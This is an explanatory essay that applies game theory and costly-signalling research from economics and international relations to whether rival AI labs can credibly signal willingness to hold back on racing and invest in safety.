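# Tying hands and sinking costs as signals of cooperation between AI labs

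## Why is it hard for a lab to show its rivals that it means to cooperate?

A costly signal is an act that can convince people who have reason to doubt the sender's word, because a sender with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. Economists have used the idea to explain how sellers persuade buyers that their goods are sound, and political scientists have used it to explain how governments make threats that other governments believe. The idea also applies to companies that build advanced AI. Such a company may be willing to spend more on safety, or to move more slowly, as long as its competitors do the same. It then has to convince them that it is willing, and judge whether they are too.

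The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades the safety practices of nine AI companies, known in the field as labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Leads in this industry are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best models that anyone may download with the best that companies only sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the strongest downloadable model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. A leader that stopped alone for three months might lose most of its lead over Moonshot.

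### What the labs could cooperate on

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a fairly undemanding definition of cooperation. Under this definition, companies cooperate if each maintains some acceptable level of investment in making its systems safe, secure and socially beneficial. They can still compete over everything else.

Joint testing is a modest form of cooperation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which OpenAI (2025) described as the first exercise of its kind. Both companies had already released the models, so neither gave up much by taking part. Shared safety standards require more from companies. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up and funded a body that inspects plants and shares the results within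 the industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this scheme may have worked better than a similar one among chemical companies because a government regulator backed it and could impose real penalties.

Slowing development is the most demanding form of cooperation. A lab that delays a training run or holds back a finished model risks letting a rival get ahead, and few companies would do that for long unless their rivals also held back. OpenAI promised to go further in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would start helping that project.

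Labs cannot easily commit to cooperating by contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors will attract antitrust regulators, who try to stop companies from colluding against their customers. A written agreement to slow down could look much like collusion. Even a lawful agreement would need somebody to check that both sides kept it. So a lab that wants restraint will often have to act first, alone, and hope that its rivals understand why.

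### Two labs and four outcomes

Suppose two labs each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell of the table gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second. The sizes of the payoffs are only illustrative.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back too and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. Racing gives A more either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for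 cooperating alone. Trust doesn't help in this game, because A would still race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

The payoff for racing alone might be 2 instead of 4 if a lab that does so bears part of the danger it creates, or loses customers who dislike what it did. Changing both 4s to 2s turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B races, A does best to race, getting 1 rather than 0. Both holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

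Askell and colleagues treat that expectation as a probability. Let p be the chance, in Lab A's estimation, that B will hold back. Let a, b, c and d be A's payoffs from mutual restraint, from holding back alone, from racing alone and from mutual racing. A should hold back when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

In the stag hunt this comes to 3p > 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if it thinks B will probably do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma it comes to 3p > 4p + (1 − p), which no value of p satisfies. The threshold in the stag hunt rises as holding back alone becomes more harmful. If it would cripple Lab A, so that b is −3 instead of 0, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back.

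Researchers disagree about which game describes the development of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, on the grounds that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous enough to put states in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. This argument applies only partly to companies, because a company can lose no more than it has, while a state risks its survival. Askell and colleagues point out that firms may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes. In the two-firm model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the level of disaster risk determines whether only racing is stable, only restraint is, or either can be.

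Repeated competition makes the outlook for cooperation somewhat better than a payoff table for a single round suggests. Labs compete again with every new model, so one that exploits its rival this year can expect retaliation the next. The threat of retaliation makes it less attractive for a lab to race while its rival holds back, which moves a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. This effect is weaker if progress is very fast, because a lab with a large enough lead may never face retaliation.

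### Trust as a condition for cooperation

Three people at OpenAI wrote the 2019 paper, which is about the pressure on companies to cut safety work in order to move faster. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, the p in the inequality above. The other four concern the payoffs: a large gain from mutual restraint, little to lose by holding back alone, little to gain by racing alone, and a heavy loss for everyone if all race.

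In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, OpenAI warned of negative spirals, in which one company loses trust and stops cooperating and others then follow. It hoped that trust could also build in the same way. It suggested that a lab might earn trust by disclosing what it spends on safety, committing publicly to a high standard, and working with other labs on safety benchmarks. A sceptical rival should not give these equal weight. Publishing a commitment costs almost nothing, while a safety budget, if outsiders can check it, is at least money that the lab did not spend on something else.

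Askell and colleagues noted in a footnote that companies that stand to gain from cooperation should be willing to give up more to show credibly that they intend to cooperate. Their main practical proposal was for labs to be more open by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors and letting outsiders examine individual systems, preferably in small steps that each side can match before taking the next. Openness works best for facts that outsiders can observe. They cannot yet observe what a lab will do in a year, when a rival has held back and the lab is tempted to take advantage.

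### Why a lab's word is not enough

Economists call information private when one side has it and the other does not. Some of what a lab knows about its own technology is private. For example, Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores as those in his comparison earlier, with unreleased models. A lab's intentions are even harder to observe.

Game theorists call the sender's true intentions its type. Here a lab is either a reciprocator, which holds back if its rival does, or a racer, which exploits a rival's restraint if it can. The two types differ only in the value they place on racing while the other lab holds back, which is 2 for a reciprocator, as in the stag hunt, and 4 for a racer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Lab B cannot see Lab A's type. If B is a reciprocator, it wants to hold back against another reciprocator but not against a racer.

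Real companies are more complicated than the model. Founders, investors and engineers may want different things, and a lab that sincerely intends to hold back may change its mind within months. A lab's conduct is also hard to interpret. Askell and colleagues concede that a company can neglect safety without intending to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

Lab A cannot convince Lab B that it is a reciprocator just by saying so. Suppose that B will hold back if it believes A and race if it does not. If B believes the claim, a reciprocator gets 3 instead of 1, and a racer gets 4 instead of 1. Both will therefore make the same claim, and B learns nothing from it. Statements that a lab can make and break without losing anything are called cheap talk.

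Talk can still help two labs that already know each other to be reciprocators. A conversation may be all they need to settle on restraint when they might otherwise have drifted into racing. Even then, an announcement of restraint is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reciprocator that had decided to race out of fear would make the same announcement. It would still want its rival to hold back, since racing brings it a payoff of 2 against a restrained rival and 1 against another racer.

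Seven expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute compared what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They judged the stated commitments to be an unreliable guide to actual safety practice. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, since good intentions that gave way under pressure would produce the same gap between words and conduct. Either explanation would be about equally discouraging to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

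### Acts that a racer would not copy

Lab A therefore needs to do something it would not do if it were a racer. Suppose that some act lowers a reciprocator's payoff by 1 and a racer's by 4, and that B holds back only if it sees the act. Letting outside inspectors watch every training run might be such an act, since inspection would harm a lab that plans to break its word far more than one that plans to keep it. A reciprocator that performs the act ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, which beats the 1 it would get from mutual racing. A racer that performs it ends up with 4 − 4 = 0, and would do better not to. Only a reciprocator would perform the act, so it is a separating signal, one that lets B tell which type A is.

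If the same act cost each type 1, the racer would also perform it, for a net payoff of 3. Both types would then send the signal, which is called pooling, and B would learn nothing about which type it faces. Expense alone therefore proves little, because a racer may be just as willing to bear it. The signal's cost must differ between the two types by enough to deter the racer.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) drew what is a standard distinction in political science between two kinds of costly signal that state leaders might use. It built on an earlier idea about tied hands, which *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. Sinking costs means spending something up front that the sender can't recover whatever it does next, like a suitor who buys an expensive ring he can't return. Tying hands means doing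 something that is easy now but will hurt the sender if it later breaks its word, like a smoker who tells every colleague that she has quit.

Tying hands changes the payoffs of Lab A's later choice, while sinking a cost does not. If A was a racer before it spent the money, it still gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so the spending helps B only if a racer would have declined to spend. Suppose instead that A publicly promises to hold back as long as B does, and that breaking the promise would lower its payoff by 2 because customers and staff would leave. Racing alone is then worth 2 to a racer instead of 4, and even a racer does better to keep its word.

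## How do sinking costs and tying hands work in Fearon's models?

Fearon built his models for governments that threaten to fight, so the sender of a signal wants to look tough rather than trustworthy. A defender holds something of value, such as a territory, and a challenger may try to take it. A challenger that expects a war will probably not try. Every defender therefore wants to seem willing to fight, so a bare threat is cheap talk that the challenger has little reason to believe.

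Thomas Schelling had approached the same problem through haggling. A buyer who names a maximum price may be bluffing, since any buyer would like the seller to think the maximum is low. In the 1950s, as Reiter recounts, Schelling applied this to the American policy of answering even minor Soviet aggression with nuclear war. The threat was hard to believe because carrying it out would have been suicidal. Schelling's remedy was to leave the threatening country as little choice as possible about carrying it out. The practice long predates Schelling. During the Peloponnesian Wars, Greek cities exchanged hostages to back their peace agreements, so a city that broke its word could expect the other side to kill the hostages it had given.

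*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that the economist Michael Spence described both kinds of signal for markets in the 1970s. Spence's seller can show that its goods are sound by paying for something that would cost a seller of poor goods more, a cost it bears whatever the buyer does. It can also offer a contract that depends on what the buyer later discovers about the goods, much like a guarantee. Fearon adapted the two ideas to foreign policy, and Quek has since proposed two more.

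### The moves and the payoffs

The game has three moves:

1. The defender chooses a signal of some size, m. Choosing zero means sending no signal.
2. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. It does not know how much the defender values the good.
3. If the challenger goes ahead, the defender either fights or backs down.

The defender knows from the start how much it values the good, and this valuation is its type. In the notation that the political scientist Branislav Slantchev uses for a similar game in *Military Threats*, the good is worth v to the defender. The defender would win a war with probability p, and war would reduce its payoff by c whether it won or lost. Fighting is therefore worth pv − c on average.

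| What happens | Defender's payoff after sinking a cost | Defender's payoff after tying its hands |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | v − m | v |
| Challenge, and the defender fights | pv − c − m | pv − c |
| Challenge, and the defender backs down | −m | −m |

Fearon defined sunk-cost signals as acts that are costly to take but "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". The defender pays m at the first move, so m is subtracted from its payoff in every row. With tying hands, the defender pays m only if it backs down, so m appears only in the bottom row.

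At the third move the defender compares fighting with backing down. After sinking a cost, it fights if

pv − c − m > −m, which simplifies to pv > c

The signal has dropped out. The money has gone either way, so it can't make fighting any more or less attractive than backing down. After tying its hands, the defender fights if

pv − c > −m, which is the same as pv > c − m

Here the signal stays in, and a larger m makes the defender willing to fight for less.

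Suppose the defender values the good at 60, has an even chance of winning a war over it, and would bear a cost of 40 from fighting. Fighting is worth 30 − 40 = −10 and backing down is worth 0, so without a signal the defender would back down. If it first sinks a cost of 40, fighting is worth −50 and backing down −40, so it still backs down. If it instead ties its hands by accepting a penalty of 40 for backing down, it fights, because fighting is still worth −10 but backing down is now worth −40.

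Fearon's main example of such a penalty was the audience cost, a term he introduced in 1994 for the political damage leaders suffer at home if they make a threat and do not follow through. More broadly, an audience cost is the penalty that voters, customers, staff, investors or others impose on a sender who breaks a public commitment. Fearon argued that democratic leaders face higher audience costs than dictators, and that this makes their threats more credible. He offered this as one reason democracies rarely fight each other. In the model, he assumed rather than showed that audiences reliably punish broken promises.

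### Why nobody bluffs

In these models, a defender bluffs by creating or paying a cost and then backing down when challenged. Fearon found that no defender bluffs in equilibrium with either kind of signal.

The reason is easiest to see with tied hands. If the defender in the example accepted a penalty of only 5, backing down would be worth −5, which is still better than fighting at −10, so it would back down. A defender that meant to fight could just as well have accepted a penalty of 40, because it would never expect to incur it. The challenger can work this out, so it concludes that a defender with so small a penalty is probably not serious, and it is not deterred.

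Sunk costs have to be large enough to deter bluffers. Suppose that one challenger in five would go to war over the good regardless, and that the other four challenge only if they expect the defender to give way. As before, the chance of victory is even and war costs 40, so without a signal a defender fights only if it values the good at more than 80. A convincing signal would let the defender keep the good four times in five. That is worth about 64 to a defender that values the good at just under 80, so the signal has to cost 64 to keep bluffers out. A defender that values the good at 60 would gain only 48 from the signal, so it would not send it.

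In both models, a defender should either send a signal that convinces the challenger or send none. If a smaller signal left the challenger in doubt, determined defenders would gain by sending a larger one to set themselves apart. The challenger would then treat the smaller signal as a sign of weakness, so no defender would send it.

Real leaders often send half-hearted signals, which Fearon recognised as a puzzle for his theory. In his model, rivals infer that a half-hearted signal comes from a bluffer. That inference looks plausible, but rivals do not seem to draw it in every actual crisis. A rival can still use his reasoning to ask why a lab made a vague pledge if keeping a precise one would require no sacrifice. The lab may be leaving itself room to renege, or it may be unsure how much it would have to sacrifice to keep a precise pledge. Fearon's model excludes the second possibility because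 the defender knows its own payoffs.

### Why tying hands pays better and risks more

Fearon's second result was that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The same numbers illustrate why. Fighting is worth 10 to a defender that values the good at 100, so it would fight even without sending a signal, while a defender that values the good at 60 would not. In the middle column, each defender may sink a cost of 64 or stay silent, and in the right-hand column, each may accept a penalty of 40 for backing down.

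| Value of the good to the defender | Result with sinking costs | Result with tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sends the signal and gets 18 on average; one chance in five of war | Sends the signal and gets 82 on average; one chance in five of war |
| 60 | Stays silent, gives up the good and gets 0; no war | Sends the signal and gets 46 on average; one chance in five of war |

The determined defender keeps the good four times in five and fights once in five, for an expected payoff of 82 before accounting for the signal. Sinking a cost reduces this payoff by 64, even when the challenger stays away, leaving 18. Tying hands leaves it at 82, because the determined defender never backs down and so never incurs the penalty for doing so.

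The extra danger comes from the defender that values the good at 60. If it can only sink a cost, it gives up the good peacefully. If it can tie its hands, it gambles. Four challengers in five leave it alone, but the fifth forces it into a war it would have preferred to avoid, because backing down has become even worse than fighting. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally tie their hands where they can. He suggested that this helps explain why so many international crises look like contests in creating audience costs.

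### Commitment and signalling

The political scientist Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling, which shows the other side what kind of sender it faces, from commitment, which changes what the sender will do. Her field had often confused the two. A sunk cost can only signal, while tied hands can also commit the sender.

Martin's own model is about cooperation, so it is closer to the position of two labs. Country A decides whether to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization. Country B then decides whether to cooperate with A, and if B does, A either cooperates in return or reneges. B cannot tell whether A is reliable or unreliable. A reliable country gains more from cooperation than an unreliable one, but without an institution even a reliable country would renege. Martin's reliable type is therefore more easily tempted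 than a reciprocator.

Suppose reneging is worth 10 to A, and cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable country and 2 to an unreliable one. If the institution fines members more than 8 for reneging, both types keep their word, so B can cooperate safely without learning which type A is. Martin calls this a strong commitment.

She thinks most real institutions are weaker. With a fine of 7, reneging is worth 3. A reliable country prefers to cooperate and an unreliable one prefers to renege, but both join because joining is free and might lead B to cooperate. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A join. If B gains 4 when A cooperates and loses 6 when A reneges, it should cooperate only if it already thought A was more than 60 per cent likely to be reliable.

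An entry fee, which is a sunk cost, can solve B's problem. An unreliable country can gain at most 3 by joining and then reneging, while a reliable one can gain 6 by joining and cooperating. If the fee is between 3 and 6, only the reliable country joins. If it is below 3, unreliable countries join at least some of the time. If it is above 6, nobody joins, and the members lose partners they wanted. The members therefore have to set the fee within a fairly narrow range without knowing exactly what cooperation is worth to each applicant.

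Researchers have tried to tell the two effects apart in practice. Martin cites Jana von Stein's work on a clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which countries promise to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that signatories complied because they were the countries that could easily do so, and that signing itself constrained them little. Yoram Haftel, by contrast, found that a treaty protecting foreign investors was followed by more investment only after both countries had ratified it, and that a signature alone had no such effect. This suggests that investors cared more about the commitment than about what signing revealed.

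The same question applies to a lab that keeps a safety promise. If a penalty is all that keeps the lab from racing, its rival is safe only while the penalty lasts.

### Acts that sink costs and tie hands at once

Fearon described his two signals as ideal types and thought pure examples were rare. When President Clinton threatened to intervene in Haiti, for example, assembling the troops cost money, but Fearon argued that the size of the mobilisation also exposed Clinton to heavy audience costs at home.

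Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilising not only spends money a government cannot get back but also makes it more likely to win. Mobilising therefore raises p in the condition for fighting after a sunk cost, pv > c. Take again the defender that values the good at 60. If mobilising raises its chance of victory from a half to four-fifths, fighting is worth 48 − 40 = 8, leaving aside the money already spent, and backing down is worth 0. The defender is now willing to fight, even if nobody at home would punish it for backing down. Slantchev could think of few military measures that only sink costs, apart perhaps from exercises far from the likely war zone. Fearon had noted the problem in a footnote but did not build it into his models.

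In Slantchev's model, both sides choose how far to mobilise, and a side's chance of winning depends on how its forces compare with its opponent's. This makes bluffing possible in equilibrium, because more troops make war worse for the opponent as well as more attractive to the sender. The opponent may therefore give way even if it isn't sure that the sender would fight. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the opponent and war would cost it 40. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning, war is worth −20 to it, and it gives way once it puts the chance of a fight above 83 per cent. If it has no chance of winning, war is worth −40, and it gives way above 71 per cent. A stronger army therefore allows a larger share of the governments that mobilise to be bluffing. This may partly explain why real leaders bluff, which puzzled Fearon.

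Mixed signals also weaken the case for preferring tied hands. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on mobilisation in crises, finds that spending can be the better choice when it adds to military strength, because the arms remain useful if the threat fails and war comes.

AI labs' actions can also combine sunk costs with tied hands. A lab that hires a large safety team spends money and takes on employees who may protest or resign if it later breaks its promises. A rival would have to judge the two effects separately, because the salaries already paid give the lab no reason to keep its promises, while the prospect of losing staff might.

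### Tests on alliances and nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have tried both kinds of signal to protect their allies. They have tied their hands by signing defence treaties, which put their reputation at risk if they stay out of a war, and they have sunk costs by stationing nuclear weapons on allies' territory, which is expensive. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared the two signals by assembling a new dataset on foreign nuclear deployments and testing whether protected countries suffered fewer attacks between 1950 and 2000.

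Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks considerably, and stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil added nothing. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), the same two researchers' summary for general readers, gives more detail. They identified all 23 publicly known deployments since 1945. Many host countries were never attacked, but neither were many countries without the weapons, and the difference between the groups was statistically negligible. Alliances with nuclear powers also deterred attacks far better than ordinary alliances.

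These results fit Fearon's view that leaders do better by tying their hands, but they do not prove it. Governments may have put nuclear weapons where they most feared an attack, which would hide some of the weapons' deterrent effect. An alliance with a nuclear power also brings the protection of its long-range missiles, so the treaty's effect may come as much from military strength as from reputation.

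Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found more support for sunk costs in a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the members judged a country to be, and the same was true of the public. The members differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were related more to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. Real recipients may therefore disagree about what the same act means, unlike the challenger in Fearon's model, which draws the correct inference from whatever it sees.

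Small troop deployments are a harder case for the theory of tied hands. Schelling thought a few soldiers stationed abroad could work as a tripwire, because their deaths would make it very hard for their government to stay out of the war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) attributes North Korea's decision not to attack in 1949 to the substantial American force then in the South. North Korea invaded in 1950, when only a small force was there. Two years in one country are thin evidence, but they suggest that the number of soldiers mattered more than the risk to American honour.

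### How often do states really tie their hands?

Reiter doubts that governments follow Fearon's advice. He argues that leaders avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, one they would regret having promised to fight. To make a threat more credible, they are more likely to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. In Fearon's model, the defender that values the good at 60 accepts a one-in-five chance of an unwanted war because it gains on average by taking the risk. Reiter thinks real leaders, especially in the nuclear age, would rarely accept that risk.

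Much of Reiter's evidence concerns acts that other scholars have counted as hand-tying. He says that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member argue that it may stay out of a given war. Taking this language into account, he finds no clear violation of any of these treaties. Martin, by contrast, cites an estimate that allies renege in about a quarter of wars. The difference may come partly from what each source counts as reneging, since a country that uses a loophole to stay out of a war has kept the treaty as written but left its ally to fight alone.

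If the treaties leave governments free to stay out of a war, we may learn little about tied hands from the finding that nuclear alliances deter attacks. Reiter argues that these alliances deter because they let members coordinate their armed forces in peacetime, which makes them stronger together.

Reiter thinks governments avoid tying their hands partly because some forms would work, and would leave them no way out. He argues that they do it only in narrow circumstances, and no more tightly than they think necessary. He limits this argument to commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and expects people to bind themselves more readily where they value flexibility less. A lab would have less to lose than a country facing nuclear war, but it would still value flexibility, because a binding promise could hold it back while a rival took the lead.

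## What changes when the signal promises restraint instead of threatening a fight?

A government that makes a threat wants its opponent to believe that their goals conflict so sharply that it would rather fight than give way. A lab that offers restraint wants its rival to believe that their goals are compatible. Political scientists use the term reassurance for signalling that one will not exploit the other side. In a crisis, a government that is unwilling to fight may bluff by pretending that it would, whereas the risk with reassurance is that a sender who means to exploit the other side pretends to be harmless.

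Most scholars accept that governments can convince an adversary that they are willing to fight. They disagree much more about whether governments can show that they mean no harm, and Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, tries to explain why. The pessimists, called offensive realists, think that states have to assume the worst of each other and that the security dilemma therefore has no solution. In this dilemma, two states that want only to be safe compete for power because neither can tell that the other is harmless. Two reciprocators that race out of mistrust would face the same dilemma.

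A sender has reason to reassure a receiver only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals and can protect itself in a way that hurts the sender. The sender's goals also can't be too hostile, or it would take what it wants right away instead of trying to look friendly. Rival labs probably meet these conditions most of the time. A wary lab can protect itself by racing, which deprives the sender of the gains from mutual restraint. But a lab that expected to win outright might not bother to look friendly.

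### Kydd's theory of trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of how two sides can escape the trap. He treats trust as one side's estimate of the chance that the other would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it. This belief about the other side's type differs from p in the stag hunt, the chance that the other lab would actually hold back, because a lab that prefers to reciprocate may still race out of fear. Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

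Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model with simple numbers. A reciprocator gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing while the other side holds back. For a racer, those two payoffs are swapped. Either type gets 0 if both race and −1 if it holds back alone. The two players choose at the same time, see each other's choice, revise their trust and then choose once more. A number α multiplies the payoffs in the first round, so a small α means that the first round has low stakes.

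Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a reciprocator. Suppose also that each expects reciprocators to hold back in the first round and racers to race, and will then trust the other only if it held back. The table shows what each type can expect over both rounds from each opening move.

| Opening stakes (α) | Reciprocator holds back | Reciprocator races | Racer holds back | Racer races |
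|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are low, a racer also does better to hold back, because it gives up little in the opening round and can exploit a trusting partner in the next. Restraint therefore doesn't show which type a player is. When the stakes are high, even a reciprocator races, because it has a two-in-three chance of meeting a racer and would lose too much by holding back against one. At the middle value, only reciprocators hold back, so a player that sees the other hold back knows it has met a reciprocator.

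For an initial level of trust t below a half, the opening stakes separate the types if

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

When t is one in three, α can be anything between 0.67 and 2. When t is one in ten, it must be between 0.20 and 0.25. Some workable value always exists, and Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's conclusion that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range is very narrow when trust is low, which is when the players most need it to be wide. Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem, and doubt that real governments can find a first step that is neither too small nor too large. Labs would find it no easier, since nobody can measure trust between companies to the nearest few per cent.

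In this model, holding back first is a risk rather than a certain loss for a reciprocator, which gains if its partner also holds back and loses only if it meets a racer. A racer that holds back loses either way, because it gives up a chance to exploit a reciprocator or lets another racer exploit it. Kydd used the theory to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

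Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game, the researchers paired two players at random, gave each a type, and told both the odds that the other was a reciprocator. They varied these odds and the opening stakes, and paid players in cash based on how well they did. After the opening round, players earned another 50 cents if they correctly guessed their partner's type.

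The mechanism worked in the direction the theory predicts. Reciprocators made up less than 60 per cent of the players who held back at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players trusted a partner more after a riskier act of restraint. Pairs of reciprocators cooperated most often in the second round when the opening stakes were moderate.

The students still cooperated far less than the theory predicted. When trust started at one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of reciprocator pairs ended up in conflict even at middling stakes. The researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes the theory predicted that every such pair would succeed. Students playing for a dollar a round are poor stand-ins for chief executives, and unlike executives they could not talk to each other. But they knew the exact payoffs and odds,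 which labs do not. If people often fail to build trust under those conditions, labs will probably find it hard too.

### What an honest sender has to pay

A pure tied-hands signal leaves a sender that keeps its word no worse off, but Yoder finds that such signals are rare in reassurance. Scholars have mostly suggested that states show good intentions by cutting their forces, passing up easy conquests, accepting arms control or buying only defensive weapons. These acts make it harder for the sender to attack, but they usually also leave it more exposed to third parties or to the receiver. By contrast, arms bought to back up a threat are useful to a government that does mean to fight.

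Terms that make a reassuring act less of a sacrifice for an honest sender also tend to make it less convincing. A hostile state would sign an arms treaty that improved its relative position, so a treaty is good evidence of peaceful intent only if it favours the receiver. Likewise, if defensive weapons are better value anyway, many hostile states will choose them too. When convincing acts require too much sacrifice, honest senders settle for weak ones, which a dishonest sender can easily copy.

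A lab faces a version of the third-party problem. If it slows down to reassure one rival, it loses time to all its competitors, including those that never intended to respond. It can make its promise conditional on what that rival does, but it can't recover the time it has already lost to the others.

Audience costs support promises less well than threats. A hawkish public has little reason to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking an assurance was smaller than for breaking a threat, or absent. Two other experiments had suggested that leaders could use audience costs to reassure, but researchers later failed to replicate them. Allies may punish a state that goes back on its word, but only if they dislike the change, matter to the sender and could credibly threaten to leave. A lab's audiences may be just as divided.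 Investors who want growth might welcome a return to racing, while employees who joined to work on safety might resign over it.

Changes in power make reassurance harder still. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its goals or its weaker position, since a hostile China would also have avoided provoking the United States. A lab that is behind has a similar reason to favour restraint, so restraint is better evidence of a lab's intentions when the lab could pull away from its rivals.

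Even when the receiver can see what the sender did, it may not know why. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity or a wish to control shipping routes, and the United States has much more reason to worry about the second. A state with hostile aims will always claim the harmless motive. A lab that speeds up can likewise tell one rival that it is only responding to another. But when both sides know they disagree, a state gains by being honest about what it wants most, because that is where it wants concessions.

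Yoder does not rule out reassurance. The receiver can hedge by offering limited resistance whatever the sender does, so that a hostile sender gains less by pretending to be cooperative. The sender can also signal through something the other side can't exploit. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rival countries, because they reveal something about a state's intentions without exposing it to an untrustworthy rival. The nearest equivalent for a lab might be a decision about how it runs itself, such as protecting employees who report safety problems. A rival could not exploit that decision, but it would have to guess how strongly good treatment of employees indicates a willingness to hold back.

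### When a sunk cost cannot separate the types

This example uses invented payoffs to compare the two kinds of signal. Lab B holds back only if it sees Lab A's signal. Lab A then sees what Lab B has done and makes its choice.

| Lab A's type | Both hold back | A races while B holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Racer | 7 | 12 | 2 |

If A sends no signal, B races, so A races too and gets 2. Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, c. A reciprocator that sends it will then hold back and get 10 − c, so it is willing to pay up to 8. A racer that sends it will exploit B's restraint and get 12 − c, so it is willing to pay up to 10. A cost high enough to deter the racer would also deter the reciprocator, so no sunk cost can deter only the racer. If the signal cost 9, only a racer would pay it, and B would be right to treat the spending as evidence that A is a racer.

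Threats work better than promises of restraint because the sender that values the good most is also most willing to fight for it. In the example based on Fearon's model, the determined defender gained more from a convincing signal than a bluffer would have. When the signal promises restraint, the dishonest sender may gain the most from being believed.

Now suppose that exploitation is worth only 8 to the racer, perhaps because B has kept enough computing power in reserve to catch up quickly. The racer would then pay at most 6 for the signal, while the reciprocator would still pay up to 8, so any cost between 6 and 8 separates the types. The reciprocator keeps less than 2 of the 8 that it gains from cooperation. B's hedge must also leave mutual restraint nearly as valuable as before. If it reduced the reciprocator's payoff from 10 to 8, the reciprocator would also pay at most 6, and no cost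 would separate the types.

### A pledge with a penalty

Under the original payoffs, A can instead signal by signing a pledge to hold back as long as B does. Signing does not lower A's payoff, but a lab punished for reneging loses 24. A racer that signs gets 7 if it complies and 12 minus the expected penalty if it cheats. If its audiences punish half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 12 and cheating yields 0, so the racer signs and complies. A reciprocator does the same, so B learns nothing about A's type from the signature. B can still safely hold back, because neither type will exploit it.

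If audiences punish only one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 2.4 and cheating is worth 9.6. The racer still signs, but it cheats. B sees the same signed pledge and is safe only if A is a reciprocator. The pledge restrains the racer as long as the chance of punishment is more than 5 in 24, or about 21 per cent.

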